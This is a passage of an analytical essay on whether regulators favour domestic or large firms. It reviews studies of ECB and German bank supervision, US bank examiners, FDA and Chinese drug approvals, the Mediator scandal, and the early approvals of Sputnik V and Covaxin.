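Lower estimates let a bank hold less capital, so the supervisor has to catch the ones that are too low. It approves each model, reviews it every year and can order the bank to use more cautious figures. But nobody can observe a company's true probability of default. If a bank estimates 1% and the company survives the year, the true figure might still have been 3%. Two supervisors can therefore follow the same rules and accept quite different estimates. The ECB describes internal models as a key determinant of minimum capital requirements, so these judgments affect how much capital a bank must hold.

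### The same borrower at two banks

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, used these estimates to measure how strict supervisors were. They used the Bundesbank's register of corporate loans from 2008 to 2017 to study the 43 German banks that calculated risk weights with their own models. Of these, 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed with the German supervisors, BaFin and the Bundesbank.

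Suppose a toolmaker borrows from one bank that moved to central supervision and another that stayed under its local supervisor. If the toolmaker's business deteriorates, both banks should raise the risk weight on its loan. Haselmann and colleagues take the change in the risk weight at the bank that moved and subtract the change at the bank that stayed. The difference can't come from the toolmaker's finances, because those affect both loans. They also control for lasting features of each lending relationship, such as one bank always demanding better collateral.

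After the ECB took over, risk weights rose by 7.1 percentage points at the banks that moved, relative to the banks that stayed. The banks that moved also raised their estimates of the probability of default by 4.1% for the same borrowers, for example from 1.70% to 1.77%. Loss rates on the loans did not change. If these banks had started lending on riskier terms, their losses should have risen too.

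The large banks had an advantage before the move, when the German supervisors were responsible for all 43 banks. From 2012 to 2014, the large banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, yet their loss rates on those borrowers were 0.6 percentage points higher. The gap in risk weights disappeared under the ECB.

The table shows how these points affect a €10 million loan. The banks that moved had an average risk weight of 46.8% before the change, and Haselmann and colleagues give the capital requirement as 10.5% of risk-weighted loans. The table assumes that risk weights at the smaller bank stay the same.

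| Lender | Risk weight | Weighted loan | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank under German supervisors | 46.8% | €4.68 million | €491,000 |
| Large bank under the ECB | 53.9% | €5.39 million | €566,000 |
| Smaller bank under German supervisors | 55.0% | €5.50 million | €578,000 |

The large bank needs about €75,000 more capital for this loan after the move, an increase of 15%. It would need about €750 million more for €100 billion of similar loans. Haselmann and colleagues put the increase at about 7% rather than 15%, but they seem to have confused percentage points with percent.

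The German supervisors already held smaller banks to roughly the standard that the ECB later applied to large ones. They evidently knew how to be strict, so error or ignorance is a weaker explanation here than it was in Ireland.

However, the higher default estimates explain only a small part of the increase in risk weights. Under the international formula, raising the probability of default by 4% raises the risk weight by less than 4%, but the average weight rose by 15%. The rest must have come from other inputs, such as the expected loss after a default. These are harder to compare, because two loans to the same company can have different terms. The stable loss rates suggest that the terms did not change much, but banks can delay reporting losses.

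### Whether bank size explains the result

The banks that moved had average assets of €205 billion, compared with €24 billion for those that stayed. Regulators in many countries were getting tougher on large banks in these years, so risk weights at large German banks might have risen even without the ECB.

Haselmann and colleagues checked this in several ways. Among banks with less than €50 billion of assets, risk weights still rose 4.1 points more at the banks that moved. They also tried a false threshold of €15 billion among banks too small for the ECB's €30 billion limit, and found no difference between banks above and below it. When they left out the ECB banks whose supervisory teams were almost entirely German, the estimated effect of the move grew from 7.1 to 8.4 points. One would expect this increase if outsiders were responsible for the strictness, but leaving out those banks also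 left a sample of larger banks.

Another comparison was between ECB-supervised banks of similar size and complexity whose supervisory teams had different shares of local staff. A German bank with a subsidiary in France gets French supervisors on its team, while one with a subsidiary in the United States gets no Americans. Risk weights rose 2.2 points more at banks with a smaller share of local supervisors.

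This is the weakest result in the study, although it looks like direct evidence that local staff are lenient. The note under the results table defines the two groups the other way around, which would reverse the finding, but this is probably a mistake because the rest of the paper is consistent. The share of local staff also differed by only about 3%, which makes an effect of 2.2 points hard to believe. At that rate, replacing half of a team would add more than 35 points, about five times the effect of moving to the ECB. Banks with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area probably also differed in ways other than staffing.

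The main result seems to extend beyond Germany. Across the euro area, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets rose 3.2 points more at ECB banks with mixed teams than at those with mostly local teams. Haselmann and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries hit hardest by the debt crisis, such as Ireland and Spain, and the others. These data are weaker evidence, though, because they cover whole banks rather than loans to the same borrower.

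### Favor for large banks, not for troubled ones

A supervisor trying to protect the local economy should be most lenient toward troubled banks, because their failure would do the most damage. If officials are instead hoping for jobs or responding to lobbying, they should favor large banks, which have more jobs to offer and more money to spend on lobbying. Haselmann and colleagues tested both predictions on the years before the move and found that large banks were favored. Banks with above-average loan losses reported almost the same risk weights as healthier banks for the same borrower, so troubled banks got little extra leniency. The researchers conclude that self-interest explains the leniency better than concern for the local economy does.

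The study is strong evidence of leniency, but it wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving regulatory capture. Haselmann and colleagues did not observe lobbying or any official taking a job at a bank. The German supervisors may have trusted large banks because those banks had more specialists to build and defend their models, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers. Large banks are also more likely to use the advanced approach, which lets them estimate more inputs themselves, so some of the 8.2-point gap may come from the rules.

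It also can't show that the German supervisors preferred German banks to foreign ones, because all 43 banks were German. It shows home bias only in the sense that an outside supervisor was stricter with the same banks. BaFin might have treated a large French bank just as gently, and the leniency may have mainly hurt smaller German banks, which had to hold more capital to lend to the same customers.

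### What a central supervisor may not know

The ECB removed the large banks' advantage, but their models became slightly worse at distinguishing safe borrowers from risky ones. Haselmann and colleagues measure this with an accuracy ratio. A model scores 1 if it ranks every company that later defaults as riskier than every company that doesn't, and 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. At the large ECB banks with mixed teams, the ratio fell from 0.634 to 0.614. At the banks that stayed with the German supervisors, it rose from 0.518 to 0.585. The large banks' lead shrank from 0.12 to 0.03.

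The spread of default estimates, relative to their average, also fell by 6% at the large banks compared with the banks that stayed under local supervisors, mostly among safer borrowers. Haselmann and colleagues argue that a well-informed supervisor can accept very low estimates for companies it knows to be safe, while a less informed one demands caution for all of them. But the ECB may have preferred caution, which would narrow the spread even if it knew the borrowers well. Haselmann and colleagues also give no margin of error for the accuracy ratios, so the drop of 0.02 could be due to chance.

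Theory gives some reason to expect a loss of information. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2021) models a system in which a central agency makes the decisions but local supervisors collect the information. In the model, information is lost when the central agency is stricter than the local supervisors would like.

Suppose the central agency restricts any bank with more than a 30% chance of failing, while the local supervisor would wait until the risk reached 50%. The local supervisor can pay for a thorough inspection, which might reveal that the risk is 40%. The central agency would then restrict the bank, which the local supervisor would consider a mistake. Inspecting is therefore less worthwhile for the local supervisor than if it made the decision itself, so it inspects less, even if it never lies or withholds information.

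A bank that expects fewer inspections may take more risk, while stricter standards push it to take less. Either effect could be larger, so centralization doesn't necessarily make banks safer. The usual remedy is for the central agency to collect information itself, but the ECB did not have the staff to do this in 2014.

The German results don't prove this theoretical model right. The banks' models became less accurate at banks with mixed teams, so the cause may have been ECB staff who were new to the banks rather than local inspectors who had lost interest. Inexperience should fade after a few years, but a conflict over standards could last as long as the system does. The data end in 2017, which is too early to tell which it was.

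Stricter supervision also had economic downsides. The banks that moved cut their lending by about 10% relative to banks that stayed and lent to the same company, and by more if the company was risky. Smaller banks took over some of this lending, so risky loans shifted toward banks under the more lenient supervisor. Companies that had borrowed only from banks that moved ended up with 2.5% fewer employees than similar companies that had borrowed only from banks that stayed. A national supervisor therefore has reason to worry that stricter supervision will reduce employment.

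### American examiners at the same banks

Each German bank had one supervisor at a time, so Haselmann and colleagues had to compare different banks. Agarwal and colleagues could compare state and federal examiners' ratings of the same American bank, because the examiners alternated. Their data cover 1996 to 2010. Ratings range from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination rotate between state and federal examiners.

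Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the more serious ones, to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. As a result, the average bank's rating got worse when federal examiners came and partly recovered when state examiners returned. If state examiners had merely been less thorough, they would have missed new problems but had no reason to reverse federal downgrades.

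The harsher ratings affected how banks behaved. After a federal examination, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits. Their lending did not grow more slowly, although lending by the German banks that moved to ECB supervision did. Severe distress was later 40% more likely when the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, but this might be because fragile banks are harder to judge.

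Local unemployment had the largest effect on state examiners' leniency, but agencies with less money and less skilled staff were also more lenient. The effect of unemployment may not contradict the German finding that troubled banks got no special treatment, because a bank with heavy loan losses is different from a region with high unemployment. The American banks were also small, with average assets of between $95 million and $160 million in 1996, so the study could hardly have detected favoritism toward very large banks.

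Agarwal and colleagues also changed their explanation. In a January 2012 version of the paper, they wrote that regulatory capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. By April 2013, they emphasized the local economy and resources instead. The gap between federal and state ratings appears in both versions, so it is much better established than any explanation of the motive behind it.

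American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports state regulators' complaint that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, which supplies some of the federal examiners. That is a fair reason to read the study carefully, but the number of bank failures would be the same whoever counted them.

### Lending in other European countries

Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019), in *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking*, looked for similar effects outside Germany. They combined loan registers from 15 European countries, with more than 280 million observations between 2012 and 2017, to test whether banks that moved to ECB supervision changed whom they lent to. They didn't measure how supervisors judged risk.

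These banks cut credit to companies that were behind on their loan payments. If a company's credit quality was one standard deviation worse, lending to it fell by about 8% in countries hit hard by the debt crisis, such as Italy, Spain and Portugal, and by about 5% in countries such as Germany and France. Lending to companies with no late payments rose by 11% to 15%. Altavilla and colleagues found no such changes in the Czech Republic and Romania, which are in the EU but were outside the SSM. That makes a Europe-wide trend a less likely explanation.

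Altavilla and colleagues' results partly agree with those of Haselmann and colleagues. The effect was strongest at very large banks, with assets of hundreds of billions of euros, and was no stronger at banks with many bad loans. But it was no stronger at banks that were merely the largest in their own country. If banks used their local influence to capture national supervisors, the leading bank in a small country should have benefited as much as a giant in a large one. Altavilla and colleagues therefore reject local capture as the explanation. They suggest that the ECB was stricter with giant banks because it considered the damage their failure could do across the euro area.

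They also found larger effects in countries with weaker public institutions, as measured by the World Bank, while financial distress made no clear difference. An updated study, *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024), added supervisors' ability and resources to the list of explanations, measured by their qualifications, hours of training and numbers relative to the banks they oversaw. A well-trained central agency would be stricter than an understaffed national one even if neither favored anybody, so some of the apparent drop in favoritism may be an improvement in competence. The update also lists employment among borrowers as a factor, which fits the American evidence that supervisors care about local jobs.

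Three of the five researchers behind the update worked at the ECB, so they were judging the effects of their employer's work. Their results also concern lending, which depends on many things besides supervision. The German study is better evidence of how supervisors judge banks, though the multi-country study gives stronger support for the view that the change wasn't limited to Germany.

### Governments still resist bank mergers

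Governments lost direct control over supervision of their largest banks in 2014, but they still care who owns those banks. Most euro-area banks remain national businesses. Capelle, Fernandes and colleagues calculate in *Barriers to a European Banking Union* that cross-border loans have made up less than 6% of bank lending to companies in the euro area since 2019. They also find that barriers are higher between countries whose banking rules differ more, even after allowing for distance, language and culture.

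Before the SSM, a national supervisor could favor a domestic buyer directly. In 2005 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and a smaller Italian bank were competing to buy Italy's Banca Antonveneta. Antonio Fazio, governor of the Bank of Italy, supported the Italian bidder, and police wiretaps recorded him privately telling its chief executive that he had approved its bid. Fazio resigned that December, and an Italian court later convicted him over the affair. This is one of the few banking cases where the favoritism itself is on record.

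The ECB now decides whether a buyer is fit to own a euro-area bank, so governments that want to influence a takeover have to use other powers. In April 2025 Italy attached conditions to a bid by UniCredit, one of its two largest banks, for its smaller rival Banco BPM, and UniCredit withdrew in July. Spain ruled that if BBVA bought Sabadell, it would have to run it as a separate company for at least three years. BBVA's bid failed that October because too few Sabadell shareholders accepted it. The ECB had cleared both bids. Each bidder was from the same country as its target, so dislike of foreigners can't explain these cases. Both governments apparently wanted influence over who lends to local businesses.

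The Italian bank UniCredit's pursuit of Commerzbank, Germany's second-largest private bank, did involve a foreign buyer. In September 2024 the German government sold some of the Commerzbank shares it had held since the financial crisis. UniCredit bought them, revealed that it already owned others, and soon made clear it was interested in a takeover. The government stopped selling and opposed the deal. On June 16, 2026 it formally rejected UniCredit's offer for the government's remaining stake of about 12%, according to Xinhua's *German government rejects Italian bank's takeover offer for Commerzbank* (2026).

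Germany's finance agency objected that the price was too low, as any shareholder might. But the government also wanted to protect Commerzbank's lending to small and medium-sized German companies, its jobs and Frankfurt's position as a financial center. None of these objections was about safety, and the ECB already supervised both banks, so a takeover would not have put Commerzbank under a weaker supervisor. The government may reasonably have feared that a bank managed from Milan would cut German lending first in a crisis. Still, its reasons for defending a domestic company were much the same as those that might tempt a national supervisor to be lenient.

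By the end of August UniCredit's stake was approaching 50% and Commerzbank's campaign against the takeover had faded (The Irish Times, *How UniCredit CEO outmanoeuvred Germany on Commerzbank*, 2026). In September the German government was asking for guarantees instead of opposing the deal (Euronews, *Germany seeks UniCredit guarantees over Commerzbank takeover*, 2026). The ECB approved the takeover in October (The Irish Times, *UniCredit close to completing takeover of Commerzbank after ECB green light*, 2026). By November 19 UniCredit had reached an agreement with Berlin, and Commerzbank welcomed UniCredit's commitments (Euronews, *Commerzbank welcomes UniCredit commitments after Berlin agreement*, 2026). The German government won concessions but could not make the ECB refuse the buyer.

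## Medicine approvals for domestic and foreign companies

Home bias is easier to test in drug regulation than in aviation or banking because drug regulators judge many products from both domestic and foreign companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews dozens of new drugs a year, many of them from Swiss, British or Japanese companies. The FAA, by contrast, does not carry out the full initial certification for any foreign manufacturer comparable to Boeing, and the German bank study covered only German banks.

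A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, it gives the drug to a few volunteers, mainly to check safety. In phase 2, it looks for the right dose and early signs of benefit. In phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, to find out whether the drug works. The company then sends the results to the regulator, which can approve the drug, ask for more evidence or turn it down. A biased regulator could approve domestic drugs sooner or on weaker evidence. Most researchers have studied speed because it is much easier to measure.

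### Foreign companies at the FDA

The best-known test found no sign that the FDA favored American companies. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the agency between 1979 and 2000 to find out why large companies got approval sooner. If the reason was political influence, American companies should also have done better than foreign ones, which can't legally contribute to American election campaigns and usually employ fewer Americans. Instead, the researchers report that foreign companies got approval about two months faster on average.

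An earlier study, Olson's *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (1997), found the same pattern in FDA reviews from 1990 to 1992. Companies that specialized and spent heavily on research got faster decisions, and so did foreign companies. Olson concluded that reviewers treat a company's characteristics as clues to the quality of its application.

Carpenter and colleagues used a duration model, which estimates the chance that the FDA will approve a pending drug at each point in its review. The chance starts near zero because the agency still has a lot to learn about the drug. It rises as reviewers work through the evidence, then falls because the drugs that remain are increasingly ones the FDA may never approve. The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic of the drug or company lengthens or shortens the wait.

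Unlike nearly all earlier researchers, they included drugs that the FDA had not approved. Suppose the agency approves all ten of one company's drugs after 20 months each, but approves only five of another company's ten after 20 months each and is still holding the other five after five years. A study of only approved drugs would find that the agency had treated the two companies equally. In the FDA data, adding the unapproved drugs made the estimated advantage of large companies about two and a half times as big. However, the model treats a rejected or abandoned drug as if it were still waiting for approval, and the researchers admit that this breaks one of the model's assumptions.

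The two-month figure is uncertain, partly because the researchers lacked information on many of the companies and couldn't use all 766 drugs. Their simplest model that includes nationality covers 427 drugs, and in it foreign companies waited about 21% less. After they controlled for the type of disease, the company's age, party politics and FDA staffing, the gap shrank to about 9%, which could easily be due to chance. The two months seem to come from an even smaller model of 184 drugs, but the table for that model shows about three and a half months, which could also be due to chance.

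These results are therefore poor evidence that the FDA favored foreign companies, but decent evidence that it didn't favor American ones by much. The margin of error in the 9% model is consistent with foreign companies waiting at most about 7% longer than American ones, or less than two months. Foreign companies were also about as likely as American ones to get a priority rating, which the FDA assigns before the review begins.

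### Why familiar companies wait less

Large companies did have an advantage. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15% of those from the smallest. The German bank supervisors also favored large banks, and Haselmann and colleagues suspected that self-interest was the reason. Carpenter and colleagues could test a similar suspicion about the FDA more directly because they had data on lobbying.

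Companies that spent more on lobbying got faster approvals, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many drugs each company had submitted before. A company with six more past submissions than another could expect approval about three months sooner. Going from one submission to 30 cut the wait by 15 to 18 months. The agency's familiarity with past applicants explains 30% to 55% of the large companies' advantage, depending on how the researchers treat mergers. Carpenter's model predicts this pattern for a neutral agency that learns less by waiting when it already knows the applicant.

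Experienced companies might instead have learned how to write better applications. The researchers doubt this, partly because older companies waited longer than younger ones. They also argue that a merger changes the FDA's knowledge of a company more than the company's knowledge of the FDA, and past submissions mattered more for merged companies. But merged companies also got approval seven months sooner than others, which is odd if a merger leaves the agency less certain. The lobbying data come from 1997 and 1998, so the researchers had to assume that the companies that lobbied most in those years had also lobbied most in the 1980s.

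The FDA does seem to respond to political pressure from patients. Carpenter and colleagues found that it approved drugs much faster for diseases that appeared often in the *Washington Post*. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), a later study of 1,080 approved drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006, found that the agency approved the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. Differences between diseases, not companies, explained this pattern, which suggests that the agency was responding to patients with no treatment.

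A lack of familiarity with the FDA didn't put foreign companies at a disadvantage, because many of them were multinationals that had dealt with the agency for decades. Familiarity would matter more in a country whose regulator rarely sees foreign applications.

### What happens before a company applies

Foreign companies may also have looked good because they submitted only their better drugs. A company has to pay to apply abroad and may not bother for a mediocre product. Olson suspected that foreign drugs were better but did not test this. If foreign drugs were better, equal treatment should have led to faster approvals for foreign companies, and equal waiting times would suggest bias against them.

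Companies' own choices affect when drugs reach each country. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* followed 241 drugs through regulators in the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan. The typical review took between 9 and 14 months at every regulator. But companies applied to the FDA first for 70% of the drugs, and they typically applied to the Australian regulator 18.5 months after their first application elsewhere.

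A regulator can also influence a drug's prospects before the formal review, when it decides which trials a company must run. Carpenter and colleagues note that this stage has traditionally made up more than half of a drug's time to market. A company that meets resistance may give up before applying, so its drug never appears in the data.

China is a good example of how misleading review times can be. Su, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*, found that imported drugs got through the final review faster than domestic ones, although many people believed that the regulator favored domestic drugs. The table gives the median review time in months.

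| Year of approval | Imported drugs | Drugs made in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | 19.9 | 32.5 |
| 2014–2016 | 10.0 | 34.1 |
| 2017–2021 | 14.5 | 16.7 |

Much of the gap probably came from factory inspections. The regulator inspected Chinese factories after it finished reviewing the data, which added months, and it rarely inspected foreign ones.

But foreign companies faced obstacles that these figures do not show. Until October 2017, a company could not begin trials of an imported drug in China until the drug had reached phase 2 elsewhere, and it usually needed approval in another country before it could apply to sell the drug. Imported drugs approved between 2017 and 2021 typically arrived five years after their first approval abroad. The rules therefore delayed foreign products even though the reviewers handled them quickly. Some of the delay was the companies' own choice. "Domestic"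 in this study means made in China, so drugs from a foreign-owned factory there count as domestic.

A regulator may also decide faster on a foreign drug because another agency has already checked it. Zhu and Liu (2023), in *Review time of oncology drugs and its underlying factors*, studied 137 cancer-drug applications that China approved. Drugs that had won American approval less than two years earlier were approved about 18% faster than drugs that came to China first, all developed by Chinese companies. The Chinese regulator may have trusted the FDA's judgment when little new evidence had appeared since the American approval. However, the researchers chose the two-year cutoff because it fitted the data best, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Older American approvals made no clear difference.

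The same thing could have happened at the FDA. If a Swiss company's drug was already on sale in Europe, American reviewers could see how patients there had fared. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA may take cues from other regulators and that this could distort their results.

### How little anyone has tested

Researchers have published little since on whether anything besides clinical evidence affects FDA approvals. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, searched more than 10,000 records and found only 15 studies that tested the question with data. Carpenter or Olson led more than half of them. Ten mainly measured approval speed, which is weak evidence of whether the FDA approved drugs it should have refused.

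Forrest and colleagues found no published test of whether lobbying of Congress or officials' hopes of industry jobs affected approvals. They think such influence is hard to measure, and warn against treating the lack of evidence as proof that the FDA is immune to it. Olson's later work suggests that the older results may also be out of date, because the FDA paid less attention to what kind of company had applied after companies began paying fees for reviews in 1992.

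*The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang 2023), a doctoral dissertation that the review's rules excluded, does test whether reviewers favor companies that might later hire them. It traces the careers of 724 FDA reviewers who handled 1,121 applications between 2009 and 2019. About a fifth of them later joined drug companies that had applied to the agency. Senior reviewers who made this move had approved drugs that later drew more reports of harm, and they were more lenient with companies near the place where they later worked or had studied. Agarwal and colleagues found no such effect among bank examiners. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug and how sick they are, so the dissertation's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If the finding is right, the officials favored likely employers, which would usually be companies with offices in the United States, whether their owners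 were American or foreign.

Two famous FDA decisions also helped American companies. In 2016 the agency approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, after a senior official overruled the scientific reviewers. According to Forrest and colleagues, she had raised the concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's survival. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen, against the advice of its outside experts. A congressional inquiry found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with Biogen during the review. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises on EU drug approvals, recommended against both drugs.

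Factors other than nationality could explain this, though. Patients and their families campaigned hard for both drugs, and the FDA is generally more willing than the EMA to approve a drug on early evidence. The concern about the manufacturer's survival is more troubling, since a company's finances don't affect whether its drug works. But nobody knows whether the official would have worried less about a small foreign company.

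### Mediator in France

The French company Servier sold Mediator as a treatment for diabetics, but doctors also prescribed it widely for weight loss. The drug was approved in 1974, according to Fierce Pharma's *Court reverses Servier verdict on Mediator, orders payment of €430M*. It damaged heart valves, and France did not take it off the market until November 2009. Estimates of the deaths range from at least 500 (Fierce Pharma) to as many as 1,800 (Medical Xpress, 2023).

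French regulators had reason to worry much earlier. The body turns Mediator's active ingredient, benfluorex, into the same harmful substance that it makes from the appetite suppressant fenfluramine. In 1995 the French authorities stopped pharmacists from mixing benfluorex into slimming preparations but left Mediator on sale. Companies withdrew fenfluramine worldwide in 1997 after American doctors linked it to heart-valve disease. In 1999 a French doctor reported valve disease in a Mediator patient, and a government inspectorate later concluded that the agency could have withdrawn the drug that year.

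By 2005 Servier had withdrawn Mediator from the market in Switzerland, Spain and Italy. It gave commercial reasons, so this is not clear evidence that foreign regulators were stricter. Regulators' questions may have prompted the withdrawals, and if so, France was still the more lenient country. But Portugal also left the drug on sale until 2009, even though Servier was a foreign company there.

Servier's deception explains part of the delay. In March 2021 a Paris court convicted the company of aggravated deception and manslaughter. The court acquitted Servier of improperly obtaining its authorization, according to Prescrire, a French drug journal. An appeal court reversed that acquittal in December 2023 and found Servier guilty of fraud, as Prescrire International's *Mediator° disaster* (2024) reports. The appeal court ordered the company to repay more than €415 million to health insurers.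 Servier said it would appeal to France's highest court, according to pharmaphorum's *Servier facing €431m penalties in new Mediator judgment*.

In 2021 the court also convicted the French drug agency of manslaughter and unintentional injury for delaying Mediator's suspension, and fined it €303,000, according to the law firm Allen & Overy. The judges found that the agency had "seriously failed in its health policing mission", in pharmaphorum's translation. Few courts have convicted a regulator over a product it left on sale. The conviction is stronger evidence of a regulator's failure than anything in the MAX case, because French officials had received reports of harm and still did not act.

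That still doesn't prove that the agency was lenient because Servier was French. Some of the agency's outside experts had worked for the company, which is consistent with capture, but a foreign company could have hired the same experts. Servier also had political connections. President Nicolas Sarkozy, who had once been one of its lawyers, gave its founder one of France's highest honors in 2009. But the agency didn't protect everything the company made. Another Servier product, the appetite suppressant Isoméride, was among the 1997 withdrawals. The Mediator case shows leniency toward a domestic company and deception by that company, but we don't know whether the agency would have been less patient with a foreign one.

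### Sputnik V in Russia

On August 11, 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had become the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine for use beyond clinical trials. The Gamaleya Institute in Moscow developed it, and Russia's sovereign wealth fund paid for much of the work and sold the vaccine abroad. They called it Sputnik V after the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957.

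At that point, Gamaleya had tested the vaccine on 76 volunteers, only 40 of whom had received both doses. The volunteers produced antibodies and had no serious side effects, according to results the researchers published in *The Lancet* in September. But the trials had no placebo group and were far too small to show whether the vaccine prevented disease. Phase 3 had not begun, and an association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia had asked the Health Ministry the day before to wait for the Phase 3 results.

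The Health Ministry had approved the vaccine under an emergency procedure that the government introduced in April 2020, and initially restricted it mainly to high-risk groups such as medical staff. The ministry was approving a product of its own institute, Gamaleya.

Sputnik V turned out to work. In February 2021 Gamaleya's researchers reported interim phase 3 results from almost 20,000 people. In the vaccine group, 16 of 14,964 people (0.11%) had fallen ill, compared with 62 of 4,902 (1.26%) in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about 92% of cases. Outside scientists pointed out inconsistencies in the published numbers and asked for the underlying data, which the developers did not release. But Hungary, which used Sputnik V alongside Western vaccines, later found it about as effective as Pfizer's.

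Foreign regulators still had doubts, mainly about how Russia made the vaccine. In April 2021 Brazil's regulator refused to allow imports. It said the manufacturer's documents indicated that some batches contained virus that could still multiply, which the vaccine's design should prevent. Gamaleya denied this. In June Brazil allowed limited imports under strict conditions. The EMA began a review in March 2021 but never recommended approval. The World Health Organization (WHO) can put a vaccine on its emergency list, which lets UN agencies buy it and helps countries without a strong regulator. The WHO found problems at a Russian factory in 2021, suspended its assessment and never listed the vaccine.

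Politics may explain some of the foreign resistance to Sputnik V, since Western governments distrusted Russia, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made further inspections harder. But by September 2021 the WHO had already suspended its assessment of the vaccine and had listed two Chinese vaccines for emergency use. About 70 countries did approve Sputnik V. Many of them had few other vaccines and could not inspect the factories themselves.

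Sputnik V's good results don't justify Russia's decision to approve it when it did, because nobody could have predicted them from 76 volunteers. Many vaccines that produce antibodies in early trials later fail. If Sputnik V had failed, Russia would have given people false confidence and made them less willing to trust the next vaccine.

### Covaxin in India

India approved Covaxin on January 3, 2021. The private company Bharat Biotech had developed it with the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), a government body that was due to receive a royalty on sales. The drug regulator and the ICMR both came under the Health Ministry, so the state had a financial interest in a product it was judging.

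Bharat had much more evidence than Gamaleya did in August. It had tested Covaxin on 755 people in phase 1 and 2 trials, and its phase 3 trial had recruited most of its nearly 26,000 planned volunteers. But the phase 3 trial had not produced results on whether the vaccine worked. On January 1, the regulator's expert committee suggested that Bharat speed up recruitment and consider an interim analysis of efficacy. The next day, the committee recommended approval. Bharat had given it more information, including a study in monkeys, but still no evidence that Covaxin protected people.

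The committee restricted Covaxin to emergency use "in clinical trial mode". This meant that recipients signed a form acknowledging that nobody had yet established its efficacy, and health workers monitored them for side effects. Most could not choose the other vaccine.

Covaxin worked too, although less well than the best Western vaccines. By the end of the trial, 24 people in the vaccine group fell ill, compared with 106 in the placebo group, an efficacy of about 78%. The WHO listed the vaccine on November 3, 2021, ten months after India approved it. In April 2022 the WHO suspended supplies through UN agencies after its inspectors found manufacturing problems, but it said the vaccine was effective and there were no safety concerns.

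Other regulators had been more cautious before the full results came out. In March 2021 Brazil refused to certify Bharat's factory, though it later allowed limited imports. In June 2021 the FDA advised Bharat's American partner to seek full approval, which requires more data, instead of an emergency authorization. By then Americans had plenty of other vaccines, so the FDA had less reason to hurry than India's regulator did.

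India's treatment of Pfizer allows a more direct comparison. Pfizer applied for emergency approval in early December 2020, a few days before Bharat. Its phase 3 trial of about 43,000 people had shown 95% efficacy, and Britain had already authorized its vaccine. In February 2021 the Indian regulator's experts declined to recommend approval. They mentioned side effects reported abroad and objected that Pfizer had no plan to study the vaccine in Indians. Pfizer withdrew its application.

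The experts accepted a domestic vaccine with no efficacy results and turned down a foreign one with excellent results. This is probably the clearest home bias in the medicine cases, but there is another explanation. Indian rules normally required local data, which Bharat had because it had run its trials in India. Pfizer's vaccine also needed storage at about −70°C, which few Indian clinics could provide, though the experts did not give this as their reason. In April 2021, with infections rising fast, India stopped requiring local trials before approval for vaccines that certain foreign regulators or the WHO had already cleared, a change the government could presumably have made in January.

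### Emergency, prestige and favor to a company

An emergency is a legitimate reason to approve a vaccine early. If thousands of people are dying each week, a vaccine with a decent chance of working may be worth using before the final trial results arrive. Regulators around the world lowered their usual standards in 2020, so early approval alone isn't evidence of favoritism.

The table compares five vaccines. It counts China's limited emergency use as an approval, although it covered only selected groups at first.

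| Vaccine | Early national approval | Evidence at the time | WHO listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinopharm | China, July 2020 | Early trials, no efficacy results | May 2021 |
| Sputnik V | Russia, August 2020 | 76 volunteers, no efficacy results | None |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Britain, December 2, 2020 | Phase 3 results from about 43,000 people | December 2020 |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Britain, December 30, 2020 | Interim efficacy results from about 11,600 people | February 2021 |
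| Covaxin | India, January 2021 | 755 volunteers, no efficacy results | November 2021 |

Britain also moved quickly, but it waited for efficacy results and approved an American and German vaccine four weeks before the one its own scientists had developed at Oxford. British ministers boasted about being first, so national pride was involved there too, but it didn't require the vaccine to be British.

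The FDA resisted pressure from President Trump to authorize a vaccine before the November 2020 election, even though the leading candidates came from American companies that his government was supporting. In October the agency published guidance asking for at least two months of follow-up on half of the volunteers, which made approval before the election practically impossible. Trump called this a "political hit job". The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, nine days after Britain did. An agency with some independence can therefore resist its own government on a prominent national product, although the FDA had yielded on other treatments earlier that year. In March it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug Trump had promoted, and it withdrew the authorization in June because the drug was unlikely to work.

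The emergency only partly explains Russia's approval of Gamaleya's vaccine in August 2020. People were dying of COVID-19, but Gamaleya had few doses and Russia didn't begin mass vaccination until December, so the early approval protected few people. Being first brought Russia a great deal of publicity, and prestige explains the timing better than need does. Favoritism toward a company hardly explains the approval, because the state owned the developer.

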